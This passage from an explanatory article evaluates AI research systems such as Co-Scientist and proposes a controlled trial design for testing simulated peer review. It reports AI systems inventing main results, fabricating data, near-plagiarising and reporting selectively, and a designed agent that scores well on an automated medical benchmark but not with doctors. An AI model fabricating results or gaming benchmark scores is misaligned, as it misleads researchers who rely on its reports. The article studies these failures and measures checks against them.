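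The system also wrote recipes for growing single-layer films of three semiconductors, and each worked on the first attempt. Preparing a recipe took minutes instead of the usual days, according to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder. People still had to load the samples. The crystals from the fast recipes were smaller and less even than those from optimised ones, and Schmidgall said it was unclear whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

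In biology, the system predicted the patterns that colonies of genetically engineered *E. coli* form at different concentrations of a chemical. The predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements on three of four features of colony shape. The system was filling gaps between conditions it already had data for, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't yet predict the behaviour of an entirely new system.

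The computer-science result is a reason for caution about automatic scores. Co-Scientist designed Agent_H, a medical question-answering system that writes many answers in parallel and refines them. It beat six leading models, including Claude Opus 5, on two versions of HealthBench, an automatically scored medical benchmark. But when three doctors compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which, Agent_H was significantly better in only one of nine categories, the risk of harmful answers.

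Even if there were no real differences, nine independent comparisons would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The finding on harm is therefore uncertain unless the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons. The automatic judge's scores also correlated poorly with the doctors' ratings. Co-Scientist had found a design that scored well on the benchmark, but doctors did not see most of that advantage.

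### Checking papers against their own experiments

Schmidgall and colleagues also tested whether added checks make AI-written papers more reliable. Thirty experts reviewed 150 papers, with three reviews per paper, without knowing which system had produced each one. The papers came from Co-Scientist with its reliability modules, Co-Scientist without them, and another system.

The modules work in two ways. They penalise invented results and plagiarism while the system is working, and they compare the numbers in a paper with the records of the code that should have produced them. TechFeed gives these results:

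| Problem | Co-Scientist with the modules | Co-Scientist without them | Other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented main result | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Entirely invented data | 0% | – | 44% |
| Content close to plagiarism | 16% | – | 60% |

If each group contained 50 papers, 4% would be two papers, and the margin of error would run from about 0.5% to 14%. Even 14% would be a large improvement over 46%. This comparison adds or removes the modules within the same system, so it is much better evidence of what they contribute than a comparison with a different system.

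The checks worked on a problem that a program can verify. If a paper reports 91% accuracy and the log contains 71%, the program can find the mismatch without judging the science, but it can't check an untested hypothesis this way because there is no log of results. Schmidgall said that some papers still described methods that did not match the code, and that some reported only favourable data. Selective reporting is harder to detect because every reported number can be correct.

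The study measured invention, plagiarism and safety. A paper can pass all three checks and still contain a dull or mistaken hypothesis.

### What the successes leave open

Neither Gottweis and colleagues nor the Robin team tested unreviewed hypotheses from the same model in the laboratory for comparison. Without that control, a successful drug shows that the whole process, including the people involved, can produce a useful hypothesis, but not that the review made any difference.

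The same drug could have ended up in the experiment in several other ways. The model might have proposed it in its first draft. A single model with a search tool might have found it with less computation. Experts might have chosen it, or something better. Drugs picked at random from a suitable collection might also succeed fairly often, because many compounds affect cells in a dish at a high enough dose.

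Even the system's own success rate is hard to estimate from so few tests. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if each test were an independent draw from a larger set of similar candidates.

| Test of Co-Scientist | Successes | Range of plausible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, first run | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Leukaemia drugs, second run | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
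| Liver fibrosis targets | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |

These ranges cover only the hypotheses tested in the laboratory. A full count would also include research goals for which the system produced nothing worth testing, candidates that experts rejected, and projects that ended without a publication. Ten projects with one success each are a much better result if researchers started twelve projects than if they started two hundred.

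Such a count is expensive in biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal". In mathematics and programming, a system can check thousands of candidates at almost no cost, but a biological test is slow and expensive and often gives only part of the answer.

Some researchers do include a human comparison. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool compared language models with chemists and reached the conclusion given in the title. They also ran 20 repeats at each of two stages to measure how much the output varied by chance, and tested the effect of removing reference material from the prompt. Their experiment addresses whether chemists are still needed, so measuring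 the value of simulated review requires a different comparison.

### A trial of simulated review

Such a trial would have to separate revising hypotheses from choosing among them, since a system like Co-Scientist does both. One way is to use the same language model, search tools and token budget to produce four groups of hypotheses for every research question:

| | Chosen at random | Chosen by an AI tournament |
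|---|---|---|
| Independent drafts | No review | Ranking only |
| Drafts revised in critique rounds | Critique only | Full simulated review |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of critique, and comparing the columns the effect of ranking. The groups without critique could use the saved tokens for more drafts, as a laboratory choosing between the two methods would. A fifth group, in which experts propose their own hypotheses with the same access to the literature, would show whether the system is useful in practice.

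Before the trial, the researchers would define success and publish their plan. An independent person would put all the hypotheses in the same format and arrange them in random order, and the laboratory would test every one without knowing which group produced it. Experts could reject dangerous or impossible experiments, but each rejection would count in the results. If two groups produced the same hypothesis, the laboratory could test it once and count the result for both. Separate specialists would search for earlier publications of each idea, so that a rediscovery did not count as a new success.

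The size of the trial depends mostly on how much review helps. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each side of a comparison needs about

*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

hypotheses, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates. If critique doubled the rate from 20% to 40%, about 80 hypotheses with critique and 80 without would be enough. That means 40 in each of the four groups, or 160 tests before adding the experts. If critique raised the rate only from 20% to 25%, each side would need about 1,100. The formula treats the tests as independent, so the researchers would also have to allow for the fact that some research questions are easier than others.

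A cheaper version could use drug repurposing. A laboratory would first test a library of a thousand existing drugs in one assay and keep the results secret. Each group would then nominate drugs from the library, and the researchers would look up the results for those drugs. Every failure would be on record, and checking extra nominations would require no further experiments. However, this would only test whether a drug works in that assay, not whether the proposed mechanism is correct.

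Another option would be to test machine-learning ideas. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, hiring researchers to carry out 160 projects would cost about $426,000, before computing and reviews. Agents could do the work for less, but their mistakes would shrink the measured difference between the groups. Torres (2026), in *No. 023*, an issue of the newsletter The Hallway Track, reports that Claude Opus 5, the best agent on a benchmark of 70 tasks from scientists' own work, passed about 30% of them. If agents carried out ideas correctly at that rate, and a failed attempt always counted against the idea, true success rates of 20% and 40% would appear as 6% and 12%. The trial would then need about 350 hypotheses in each group instead of 80.
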